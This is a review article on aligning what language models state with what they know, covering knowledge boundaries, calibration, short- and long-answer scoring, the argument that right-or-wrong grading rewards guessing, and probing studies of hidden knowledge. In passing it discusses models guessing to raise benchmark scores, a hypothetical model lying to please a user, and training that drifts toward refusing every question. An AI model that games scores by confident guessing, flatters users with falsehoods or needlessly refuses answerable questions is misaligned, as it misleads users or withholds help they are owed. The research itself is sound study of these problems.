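# Aligning what a language model says with what it knows

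## What a language model knows, what it says, and how the two differ

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can state things for which it has no basis, and it can fail to state things that it would get right under a different prompt. Research on factuality tries to correct both failures, so that a model gives the facts it has and otherwise declines to answer.

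Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the network gets only examples of fluent language. The result is called the base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with the responses the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained at this stage is called the policy model.

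The facts stored in a model's weights are its parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that a user puts in the prompt or that a search tool returns. Expressed knowledge is what the model states. The Baidu study *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a fixed prompt and sampling method, because changing either can bring out different facts.

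The knowledge boundary separates what a model knows from what it does not know. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three such boundaries. The outward boundary includes what the model can be shown to answer correctly, the parametric boundary includes everything stored in its weights, and the universal boundary includes everything that humans know and can check with a question and an answer. A fact inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one is stored in the weights, but the model does not produce it when asked.

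### Four cases

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model may or may not know this, and in either case it may name a band or decline to answer.

| | The model names a band | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the fact | Known and stated: "Oasis" | Known and withheld: "I don't know" |
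| It does not know the fact | Unknown and asserted: "The Stone Roses", or "Oasis" by luck | Unknown and admitted: "I don't know" |

The two replies in the right-hand column are word for word the same, so the text alone doesn't show which is a failure and which is the behaviour that developers want.

A model can also withhold knowledge in ways that the table does not show. When asked for a history of the Boardwalk, it may leave Oasis out. It may also fail to recall the fact when the question is reversed. Calderon and colleagues mention this "reversal curse", in which a model can say where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk. If the model then names the Stone Roses, it has withheld a fact and asserted a falsehood in the same answer.

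*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar grid, but sorts answered questions by whether the answer was right, calling correct answers "known knowns" and wrong ones "unknown unknowns". A lucky guess of "Oasis", which is an unsupported assertion in the table above, would count as a known known.

### Consistency, truth, calibration and lying

Suppose that a model absorbed an error in pretraining and names the Stone Roses every time, however the question is worded. Its answer matches its internal state but is false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such confident errors "honest mistakes" and holds that only better knowledge can remove them. A lucky guess, by contrast, is true although nothing in the model supports it. In OpenAI's example, a model that does not know someone's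 birthday guesses September 10, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

So a statement can be consistent, meaning that it matches the model's stored knowledge, without being true, and it can be true without being consistent. Most studies blur the two because they use an answer key to decide what a model "knows". Under the test that Cheng and colleagues apply, the model with the stable false belief does not know the answer and should decline to give one, whereas a strict standard of consistency would have it name the Stone Roses. In the Baidu study, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's knowledge may be wrong and that training a policy model to match it could reinforce the mistakes. When they draw up the facts for the policy model to cover, they therefore keep only the base model's claims that Wikipedia supports. This is sensible, but it makes their target consistency with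 the true part of what the base model expresses.

Calibration concerns confidence. In the definition given by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, a model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting answers into buckets by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the buckets, weighting each bucket by its size.

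Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and implies little about any one of them. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify its errors. The ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The constant 0.6 scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, while perfect separation scores 1.

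Real models fall somewhere in between. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, and used it to measure calibration in two ways. First, the researchers asked OpenAI's models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. The models were more accurate when they gave higher percentages, but they were overconfident throughout the range. Second, the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. On this measure one model, o1-preview, was roughly calibrated.

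Lying is usually understood as asserting what one believes to be false, so a model that names the Stone Roses only because it has no information has not lied. It would come closer to lying if its internal states favoured Oasis and it named the Stone Roses because the user plainly hoped to hear that. A lie can also happen to be true, as when a model wrongly believes the answer is another band and says "Oasis" to mislead. The survey by Li and colleagues collects several definitions of honesty, including one on which a model is honest if it refrains from statements it does not believe. That definition rules out both lies and blind guesses. Under the survey's own, more demanding definition, a model must recognise what it knows and does not know, and must also express its knowledge faithfully. An unnecessary refusal fails the second requirement even though it deceives nobody about the answer.

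### Stand-ins for the boundary

Nobody can list the facts in a model's weights. The knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and Li and colleagues at Baidu describe its overlap with what the model expresses as "not directly observable". The training text can't replace such a list. Some benchmarks count every question drawn from Wikipedia as known to the model because Wikipedia is in the pretraining data, but the honesty survey by Li and colleagues objects that models do not absorb everything in that data.

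The simplest test of whether a model knows something is to ask it once and check the answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) splits its training questions this way, counting those the base model answers correctly as known and the rest as unknown. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) explain that a single answer is weak evidence because the output changes with the phrasing of the question and the method for choosing tokens. That method picks one token at a time, so it can lead the model into a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one higher probability overall.

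The common fix is to ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, a setting that lets it vary its choice of tokens, and count the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers per question and, in their main setting, counted a fact as known only if all ten were right. Calderon and colleagues drew eight and required more than half to be right. The stricter cut-off excludes more guesses but also more real knowledge. If samples are independent, a fact that the model gets right nine times in ten passes the first test only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power) but passes the second more than 99% of the time. A random guess among three bands almost never passes the first test but passes the second about 9% of the time. Neither test detects guessing when the model always names the same popular band and happens to be right.

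A definition of knowledge must also specify how many versions of a question a model has to answer correctly. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if at least one wording of the question gets the right answer. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it passes on all four of their questions, two in each direction. A model that can answer where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk knows the fact under the first rule but not the second.

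Output probabilities allow a look behind the sampled answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these along an answer gives the probability of the whole:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A researcher can then compare the probabilities of "Oasis" and "The Stone Roses", whichever one the model produced. The probability of a long answer is a product of more factors and so tends to be lower, which is why some studies correct for length. In another version, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the word "True".

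Internal states are the numbers a network computes while producing its output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. For example, *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) measures confidence using a middle layer's state as the model begins to respond. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a probe ranks answers better than any score based on output probabilities. Probing requires access to the network's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also requires labeled examples, and Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes for truthfulness worked poorly on new material.

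The last stand-in for what a model knows relies only on its output. Calderon and colleagues take a passage from Wikipedia, cut it off just before the fact, and let the model continue. For Oasis this would be the text leading up to "the Boardwalk". They also run a version that keeps the passage but replaces its final sentence with a question. If the model passes either task, they say that it *encodes* the fact, which is a weaker claim than saying it knows the fact. They switch off step-by-step reasoning so that the model cannot infer the answer from other facts. The test resembles pretraining, which makes it easier for the model, perhaps too easy, since a hundred words of context may make some answers guessable. The researchers tried to avoid choosing such facts.

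These tests use different criteria for knowledge, so a claim that a model "knows" a given share of facts means little unless it specifies the test used.

### Scores for short answers

For questions with a single answer, most studies use the three grades from Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA: correct, incorrect and not attempted. SimpleQA grades a reply that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect, even if the model adds that it is unsure.

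- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- Abstention rate is the number of questions not attempted divided by all questions.
- Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct answers divided by correct plus incorrect ones.

None of these measures refers to the knowledge boundary. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark that estimates the boundary by repeated sampling, adds two that do. Its answer rate is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Its self-knowledge rate is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or does not know and declines to answer.

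A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions and knows the answers to 40. It answers 36 of those correctly and declines the other 4. Of the 60 it doesn't know, it declines 16 and guesses on 44, getting 4 right. A more cautious version of the model declines 40 more questions: 34 that the original guessed wrong, 2 that it guessed right, and 4 that it knew the answers to.

| Score | Before | After declining more |
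|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 34% |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 85% |
| Answer rate on known questions | 90% | 80% |
| Self-knowledge rate | 52% | 84% |

The model has learned no new facts, and it withholds twice as many known facts as before (8 instead of 4). Yet its accuracy on attempted questions has risen by 35 points. Some of that gain is deserved, because declining at random would have left accuracy near 50%; the model had to decline mostly where it was wrong. But the score doesn't require a minimum number of attempts, so the model can reach 100% by answering one question it is certain of and declining the other 99.

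In published SimpleQA results, two models that declined many questions gave fewer correct answers than the models they were compared with, but were right more often when they answered. OpenAI reports that the older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. On attempted questions, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, but 44.5% of those it attempted, against 38.0%.

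The F-score combines the two kinds of accuracy by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. The more cautious version of the invented model also does slightly better on this measure, scoring 49% rather than 44%. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right.

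The term "hallucination rate" refers to more than one score. OpenAI uses it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge across subjects, reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at its high setting, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The GPT-5 figures add up to 120%, so they cannot both be shares of the same set of questions.

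Faults in the answer key affect all of these scores. Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found noisy and incorrect labels, redundant questions and an unbalanced choice of topics in it, and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

### Scores for long answers

A history of Oasis contains dozens of claims, and one grade for the whole would tell a reader very little. Researchers therefore split the answer into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information, and check every claim against a source such as Wikipedia. Language models usually do both the splitting and the checking, and their mistakes go into the score. If the source supports S claims out of T, then, in the definitions that Li and colleagues at Baidu use:

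- Precision = S/T
- Recall@K = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

Ideally, recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer contains. Nobody can list every relevant fact about Oasis, so that total is replaced by K, a fixed number of supported claims that a good answer should reach.

Suppose K is 30 and the answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported. Precision is 15/20 = 0.75, recall is 15/30 = 0.5, and F1@30 is 0.6. If the model keeps only its 4 safest claims and all are supported, precision rises to 1, but recall drops to 0.13 and F1@30 to 0.24. Making fewer claims can raise precision, just as declining questions can raise accuracy on attempted questions, but here it sharply lowers the combined score. A longer answer with 30 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones has the lowest precision of the three (0.6) but the highest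 F1@30 (0.75).

Recall in this sense does not measure where the model's own knowledge ends. A model that knows only 15 facts about Oasis and states them all gets the same 0.5 as one that knows 60 and states only 15. The score also depends on K, which differs between benchmarks. The Baidu study uses 32 for one test and 64 for two others, so an answer with 32 supported claims has a recall of 1 on the first test and 0.5 on the others.

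## Formal arguments: why scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA despite making far fewer errors. In a paper on hallucination that OpenAI released in September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none, and that tests that grade answers only as right or wrong then reward models for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added an experiment on released models.

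### Producing a statement and judging one

The argument about pretraining compares producing a valid statement with recognising one. Suppose all plausible texts divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and the training text comes only from V. "I don't know" counts as valid. The error rate, err, is the probability that the base model produces a text from E.

Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to mark each item valid or invalid. OpenAI calls this "Is-It-Valid". Any language model can serve as the marker: an item passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items marked wrongly, then

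err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much a mistake adds to the error rate in each task. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, that error adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate in generation, but only 1/(2|E|) to the error rate on the test, because random errors make up half the test items. The model can also go wrong by giving valid texts too little probability. When δ is small, it must put about as much probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid texts can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

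Suppose a model is asked about birthdays that never appeared in training, and the text it imitates always answers such questions with a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year gives each date 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for all the random errors and wrong for all the true dates, so err_iiv is 1/2. No response has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. It is actually 364/365, or 99.7%.

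The result depends on δ being small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down by a common factor would lower this loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ. A small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence. It may not hold after later training. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

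So the bound constrains base models but doesn't settle whether a finished product must hallucinate. OpenAI gives the example of a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so the bound implies that its δ must be large.

### Facts seen once

Turning the bound into a rate requires knowing how many facts the training text lacks. Nobody can count them directly, but I. J. Good published a method of Alan Turing's in 1953 that estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a text are of birthdays that appear only once, then about a fifth of any further mentions will be of birthdays the text does not contain.

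Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to show that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts seen once. Their setting had no prompts and no "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. In its model of "arbitrary facts", every question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

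err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

OpenAI gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% bound is approximate because the formula includes correction terms. With δ = 0, the formula gives a lower bound of 18% for 100 million training examples and less than 8% for one million.

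The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and has an error rate no higher than about sr. Its errors all come from questions whose answers it has never seen. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model gets wrong the facts it has seen once. The number of those facts only indicates how many questions have unseen answers. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why unseen answers lead to errors. The model's output cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so the proof can treat that answer as if someone chose it at random after training ended, and no classifier can beat chance on it.

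Real facts are seldom this arbitrary. A model whose training data never mentioned where a band first played may still have learned the band's home town, which narrows the choice. The general bound also becomes uninformative when there are few wrong answers, as in a true-or-false question, so the paper needs a separate theorem for multiple choice.

References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory. Kalai and Vempala observe that most publications appear many times in training text, on web pages and in other people's bibliographies, so there is no statistical pressure to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The Is-It-Valid bound allows for this, because a model that cannot represent a distinction will misclassify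 examples that depend on it. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must fail half the time when both are equally common. But this explains invented references only after the fact, since the singleton rate would have predicted few of them.

The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the same framework, notes that Kalai and Vempala treat as a fact any statement that the source of the documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper leaves the choice of V open but still assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Dropping that assumption would not reduce the models' errors, since false text gives them more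 errors to copy.

### The answering threshold

Later training could teach a model to decline where it has no basis for an answer. According to the paper, this only partly happens because developers judge models mostly by right-or-wrong grading, under which a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q on average and declining earns 0, so even a blind guess is worth a little. OpenAI proves that declining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes, as long as some answer would be marked correct.

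Most influential tests grade answers as right or wrong, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 while an answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Better models will not remove the incentive to guess, because some questions are unanswerable for any model, as OpenAI notes.

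An error penalty changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then the expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

which is above zero only if q > λ/(1 + λ). The table applies this to a question on which the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty | Answer only if q exceeds | Expected score for answering at q = 0.6 | Better choice |
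|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | Answer |
| λ = 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Decline |
| λ = 4.5 | 0.82 | −1.2 | Decline |

Over 100 such questions with λ = 3, a model that answers them all has an expected score of 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 points, so it scores better by declining. Declining avoids 40 wrong answers but also withholds 60 correct ones.

This threshold gives the best choice for a test-taker who knows q and wants the highest score. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace it to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 and show that a model trained step by step on the same rule can miss the threshold and drift towards refusing every question.

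No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. They therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. In the 2025 version, the instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. (That paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, the figure used in *Nature*.)

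They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple guard against hallucination, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. When the question stated no scoring rule, this check lowered accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it. But with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same answers scored higher with the check than without it. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

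When the question did state the rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because it came from a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. Without any check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. They answered too often even though the question stated the penalty for an error.

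GPT-5-mini responded more strongly to its instructions. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, but its accuracy also rose, from 16.0% to 21.8%, so it scored better under right-or-wrong grading.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Another way round the choice of penalty is to have the model always answer and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. The score must then make honesty pay. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score is highest when c equals the true probability q, and lower for every other c. The Brier score is the standard example. In the form that Che and colleagues use, where higher is better, it is

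1 − (Y − c)²

with Y = 1 if the answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = q. On the question with a 60% chance, a model's expected score is 0.76 if it states 0.6, 0.67 if it states 0.9, and 0.60 if it claims certainty. Stating the true probability scores best here because the gap between Y and c is squared. If the score were 1 minus the plain distance between Y and c, the expected score would be 0.52 for stating 0.6 and 0.60 for claiming certainty, which would reward exaggeration.

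The user, or the company deploying the model, can then set the threshold. An application where λ = 1 is reasonable would show an answer with a stated confidence of 0.6, while one where λ = 3 is reasonable would withhold it. A model trained only to answer or decline at λ = 3 does not provide this information, because its "I don't know" could mean a confidence of 0.6 or 0.01.

The Brier score also has a flaw, since it rewards a model for judging accurately whether its answer is right, even when the answer is wrong. A model that gives an absurd answer with zero confidence gets a perfect 1, more than the 0.76 it can expect from an honest attempt at the 60% question. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the expected total for an honest report is 1 + q². This grows with q, so the model gets the highest expected total by picking its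 likeliest answer and stating its confidence truthfully.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### Disputes over the incentive argument

The threshold is only useful to a model that can distinguish answers it is 60% confident in from those it is 95% confident in. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can do this well enough. The model in their earlier example, whose confidence is always 0.6, should never answer at λ = 3. They also simulated a more realistic case, a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or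 higher. Most of the published values they found for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the simulated distribution of confidence, but changing a benchmark's scoring does not remove the trade-off.

OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, still holds despite this objection, but avoiding them means giving up many correct answers. The disagreement is over how much unused ability models have to abstain well. Yona and colleagues think they have little, and cite work in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. The SimpleQA experiment suggests that they have some, since asking each question twice and comparing the answers was enough to raise every model's score at a penalty of 1. Every model also lost some correct answers, as Yona and colleagues would expect.

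Yona and colleagues propose letting the model hedge. On the 100 questions it has a 60% chance of answering correctly, a model that says "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not sure" still gives all 60 correct answers, and its 40 errors come with a warning. Yona and colleagues would no longer count those errors as hallucinations, a term they reserve for confident errors. A scoring rule with only correct, wrong and abstain has no category for hedged answers, which Kalai and colleagues accept as a limitation. They also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

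In a talk, Vempala called the OpenAI work "entirely theoretical". The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, and the later experiment shows that the incentive can make a useful check look bad. Neither involved training a model under one scoring rule and then another, so nobody has measured how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmark scores.

The argument is least useful for explaining withheld knowledge. If a model would get a fact right 95% of the time, stating it scores better on average than declining for any penalty below 19, and the advantage is even larger under right-or-wrong grading. A model that declines anyway has misjudged its chances or is responding to something other than the score. If the model stores the fact but cannot recall it when the question is worded a certain way, then q, its chance of answering correctly, is low. Declining may well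 be the best choice in that case, but the theory takes q as given and does not explain why it is low.

Long answers score worse because OpenAI's framework counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose a history of Oasis makes 30 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true. The chance that all 30 are true is only about 55%, so at λ = 3 the model should decline to write the history, even though on average more than 29 of the claims would be true. A response with only the safest claim could earn the full point, with no penalty for omitting the other 29.

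## Experiments that read a model's internal states

The scoring argument takes a model's chance of answering correctly as given. That chance can be close to zero because the model never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but almost never outputs it. Gekhman and colleagues look for the second case in *Inside-Out*. They score the same candidate answers from the model's output probabilities and from its internal states, and check which scores better rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

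### A ranking test for hidden knowledge

Their measure, K, starts from one question and a list of plausible answers, some correct and some not. The researchers pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one has the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, whereas AUROC usually pools the answers to many questions. The full definition also averages K over every wording of the question.

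K depends on where the scores come from, so a model can have several values of K for one fact. A model has hidden knowledge only if some internal score gives a higher average K than every output-based score, by a statistically significant margin.

The experiment tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Such questions have a single answer that is hard to guess by luck. Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest next token, and then 1,000 more times at a temperature of 1. On 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among these answers, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model marked the answers. The researchers checked 1,080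 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate, though most of the answers were easy to mark.

Three scores came from output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer after the model processes a question and an answer. The probe learned its weights from 2,000 other questions.

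Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how much the scores can disagree. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list has two correct answers and four incorrect ones, so there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
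| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them. That makes three of the eight pairs correct, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a much higher score, but the score ties with that of "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores below two of the BMW answers. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

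Even so, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would reject every answer on the list, including the correct ones. A high K means that the internal states separate correct answers from wrong ones, but they may still not show whether the model should answer at all.

### How much the models kept back

The probe gave a higher average K than the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be if K were 0.5 from the outputs and 0.7 from the probe. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

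P(True) was always the best of the output-based scores, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. It did especially well on Llama, which explains why Llama's gap was small. The size of the gap therefore depends on the quality of the output-based scores. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but the researchers could only try a few. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labeled questions, while P(True) relied on an instruction without examples, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

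On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. But on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it, so a test based on repeated sampling would count these facts as unknown. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that the model had produced no correct answer in any form and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer with even a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample has only a 5% chance of being absent from all 1,000.

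Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

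The probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. The last row shows how much the models could gain if they produced the right candidates more often. It is not a usable method, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained least from the probe. This can happen because K counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

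### What else a probe could be reading

A probe may succeed by learning something easier than whether an answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of their probe's training set, so it can't have memorised the maker of the Volvo B58, but it could have learned to detect plausible answers or easy questions.

The usual training sets let a probe do well without detecting whether an answer is correct. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model will assign most of them a low probability, and a probe can do well by reading likelihood. If researchers label the model's own answers, the right ones come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't. A probe can then do well by recognising the type of question, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

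*Inside-Out* therefore trains the probe only on questions that the model got right by greedy decoding. The greedy answer is the correct example, and the incorrect example is a wrong answer that the model gave to the same question at a high temperature. K also gives some protection against a probe that only recognises easy questions, because such a probe would raise the scores of all the answers to a question equally and leave their order unchanged.

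These precautions don't entirely remove the influence of likelihood, since the correct training example is always the model's first choice. But a probe that only copied likelihood could not give its top rank to an answer that the model never gave in 1,000 attempts.

The form of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probe's results. The correct training examples all match the dataset's version of the name, and so do the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. The wrong examples come from high-temperature sampling, which can produce untidy text, so a probe could score well by favouring tidy names. One way to check would be to add wrong names from the same dataset to the list of candidates. Gekhman and colleagues say they did not test whether the problems with the usual training sets would have arisen in their setup.

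The experiment also used only one wording of each question, although the definition of K calls for every wording. This matters because probes can be sensitive to wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on true and false statements. The researchers added typos, negated the statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. With simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation got worse as perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and the researchers used it to estimate how much a statement differed from the training data.

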